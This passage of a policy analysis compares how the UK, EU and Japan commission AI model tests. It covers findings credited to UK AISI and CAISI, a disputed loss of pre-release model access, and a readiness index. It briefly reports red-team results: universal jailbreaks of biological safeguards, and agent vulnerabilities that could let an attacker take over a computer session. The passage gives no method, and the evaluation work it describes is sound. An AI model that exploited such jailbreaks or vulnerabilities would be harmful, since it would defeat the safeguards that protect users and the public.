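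### The three arrangements compared

| | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit a requirement? | No published rule; ministers give instructions and partner bodies raise questions in joint work | The law sets the main questions; the scientific panel and national authorities can raise others | Ministries and agencies on the council |
| Who ranks it? | Mainly UK AISI, within ministers' instructions | The AI Office, which consults member states before a test | The council sets general direction; no published method for ranking tests |
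| Who tests? | UK AISI, with specialist partners | Developers, then the AI Office or experts it appoints | Mainly companies, using the institute's guidance; the institute joins some tests |
| Who acts on the result? | Developers, ministers and the NCSC, with no duty to respond to UK AISI | The Commission, which can restrict a model or fine its developer | Ministries, under existing laws or by giving advice |

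The British arrangement would probably be quickest for an urgent question about banks, provided the Treasury knew whom to call and the developer agreed. The EU could compel a developer that refused, but the finance ministry would have to go through another authority first. In Japan, someone on the council would have to sponsor the question. None of the three has published a procedure for getting from a ministry's written question to an answer by a certain date, which is what the ministry would most like to see.

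### Findings credited to UK AISI and CAISI

Developers' reports on their own models are one of the few public ways to compare evaluators' results. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but credit none to CAISI.

Other evidence confirms that the British institute finds many flaws. Beaumont wrote that its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star published in May 2026, reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Developers told the institute how they had tried to fix the problems, so its findings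 had some practical effect.

But CAISI has found flaws too. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined with other techniques to take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These counts aren't enough to judge which evaluator is better, because one serious flaw may matter more than many small ones.

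CAISI's absence from the two 2026 reports could also be partly due to its smaller budget. Suppose UK AISI finds an average of three flaws per report, and CAISI, with about a sixth of the money, finds them at a sixth of the rate. CAISI would then average half a flaw per report. If flaws turn up at random, the chance that it finds none in two reports is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so its absence is weak evidence of bad organisation.

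The kind of test also matters. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and an evaluator can't find a way around a safeguard that the developer has removed. A biosecurity official could learn a great deal from such a test even if it added nothing to the developer's list of vulnerabilities. Developers also choose what to publish, and some of CAISI's work is secret. A fair comparison would require knowing which tests each evaluator ran and what it told the developer privately.

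Even a complete list would mostly measure how good the testers are, not whether they had answered the departments' questions. An evaluator could find 20 ways to make a model explain dangerous chemistry and still not have answered the finance ministry's questions about banks.

### Why money, law and access confuse the comparison

The number of findings depends on whether the evaluator can get access to the model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute therefore could not look for flaws before the release, however well Britain organised its questions.

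Accounts differ on how far the problem spread. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until an American review was complete, but noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office said in September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which makes a complete block throughout the period unlikely.

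By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British departments should plan for the possibility that access won't last. In a requirement, they could name an older or downloadable model for the institute to test if it doesn't get the new one, and state how much less useful the answer would then be.

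Legal systems affect the results in a similar way. The Commission can demand access, so it may get evidence that an evaluator relying on voluntary access never sees. It may also learn less from informal conversations, because a developer that fears a fine will have its lawyers check every answer. The American government has no general power to require tests, but it has export controls and jurisdiction over most leading developers. British ministers have neither advantage. If UK AISI produces more useful findings than an evaluator elsewhere, its budget, its staff and developers' willingness to cooperate could explain this at least as well as its place in government.

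Comparing the same institute before and after a reform would remove some of these differences, but UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office is a poor test. The institute got a new director within weeks of the move and lost access to an important model soon afterwards, so it will be hard to tell which of the three changes affected its results in the autumn of 2026.

### What the November 2026 index measures

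The World Internet Conference tried to compare governments more systematically in its index of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. The index includes the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States. It also includes France, Germany and Italy but not the EU as a bloc, so it can't cover the AI Office as it would a national evaluator.

One of its 22 main indicators concerns coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators. It has seven parts:

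1. a national coordinating body or lead department
2. published responsibilities for that body
3. a regulator with legal powers
4. a national AI safety institute or something equivalent
5. meetings and results from the coordinating body
6. guidance, reports or enforcement decisions from regulators
7. joint rules or joint action by several departments.

More than half of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for this indicator. Governments have evidently found it easier to create a committee than to give testers the time, models and information they need. Only seven countries have stable arrangements for funding and the capacity to carry out policy. Fewer than 40% have them for red teaming and testing whole systems, and about a quarter have them for reporting incidents and near misses.

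The coordination indicator is a useful checklist for a government starting from nothing, but much less useful for finding out whether a department can get an answer.

| Question | Nearest part of the indicator | What the indicator misses |
|---|---|---|
| Who may submit a requirement? | The coordinating body's responsibilities | Whether a health or finance official can send it a question |
| Who ranks it? | The body's meetings and results | Whether anyone at those meetings can refuse a request |
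| Who tests? | A national AI safety institute | Whether the institute gets the right model before the decision |
| Who acts on the result? | Regulators' powers and decisions | Whether a test result influenced any of those decisions |

In June 2026, the United States had CAISI, a taskforce of more than ten agencies, and three departments working together on a testing process, so it could have offered evidence for most of the seven parts. But developers still could not tell which office's approval they needed, a problem that a checklist of institutions would not have revealed.

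The index also relies on public information and leaves out military uses of AI. A government with an excellent secret process could look worse than one that publishes the minutes of a committee with no influence. The index could also overrate a government whose officials don't follow the process they describe publicly. It covers evidence up to 31 August 2026, after UK AISI's move but before the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 and before the creation of the Super Intelligence Force and the British cabinet committee. The conference warns against reading its results as a ranking.

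Governments could make a better comparison possible by publishing each year how many requirements departments submitted, how many the evaluator answered before the decision date, how many it refused, and how often an answer changed what the department did. None of these figures would reveal a secret threshold or a company's unreleased product. A ministry could also use them to judge whether submitting a question was worth the trouble.
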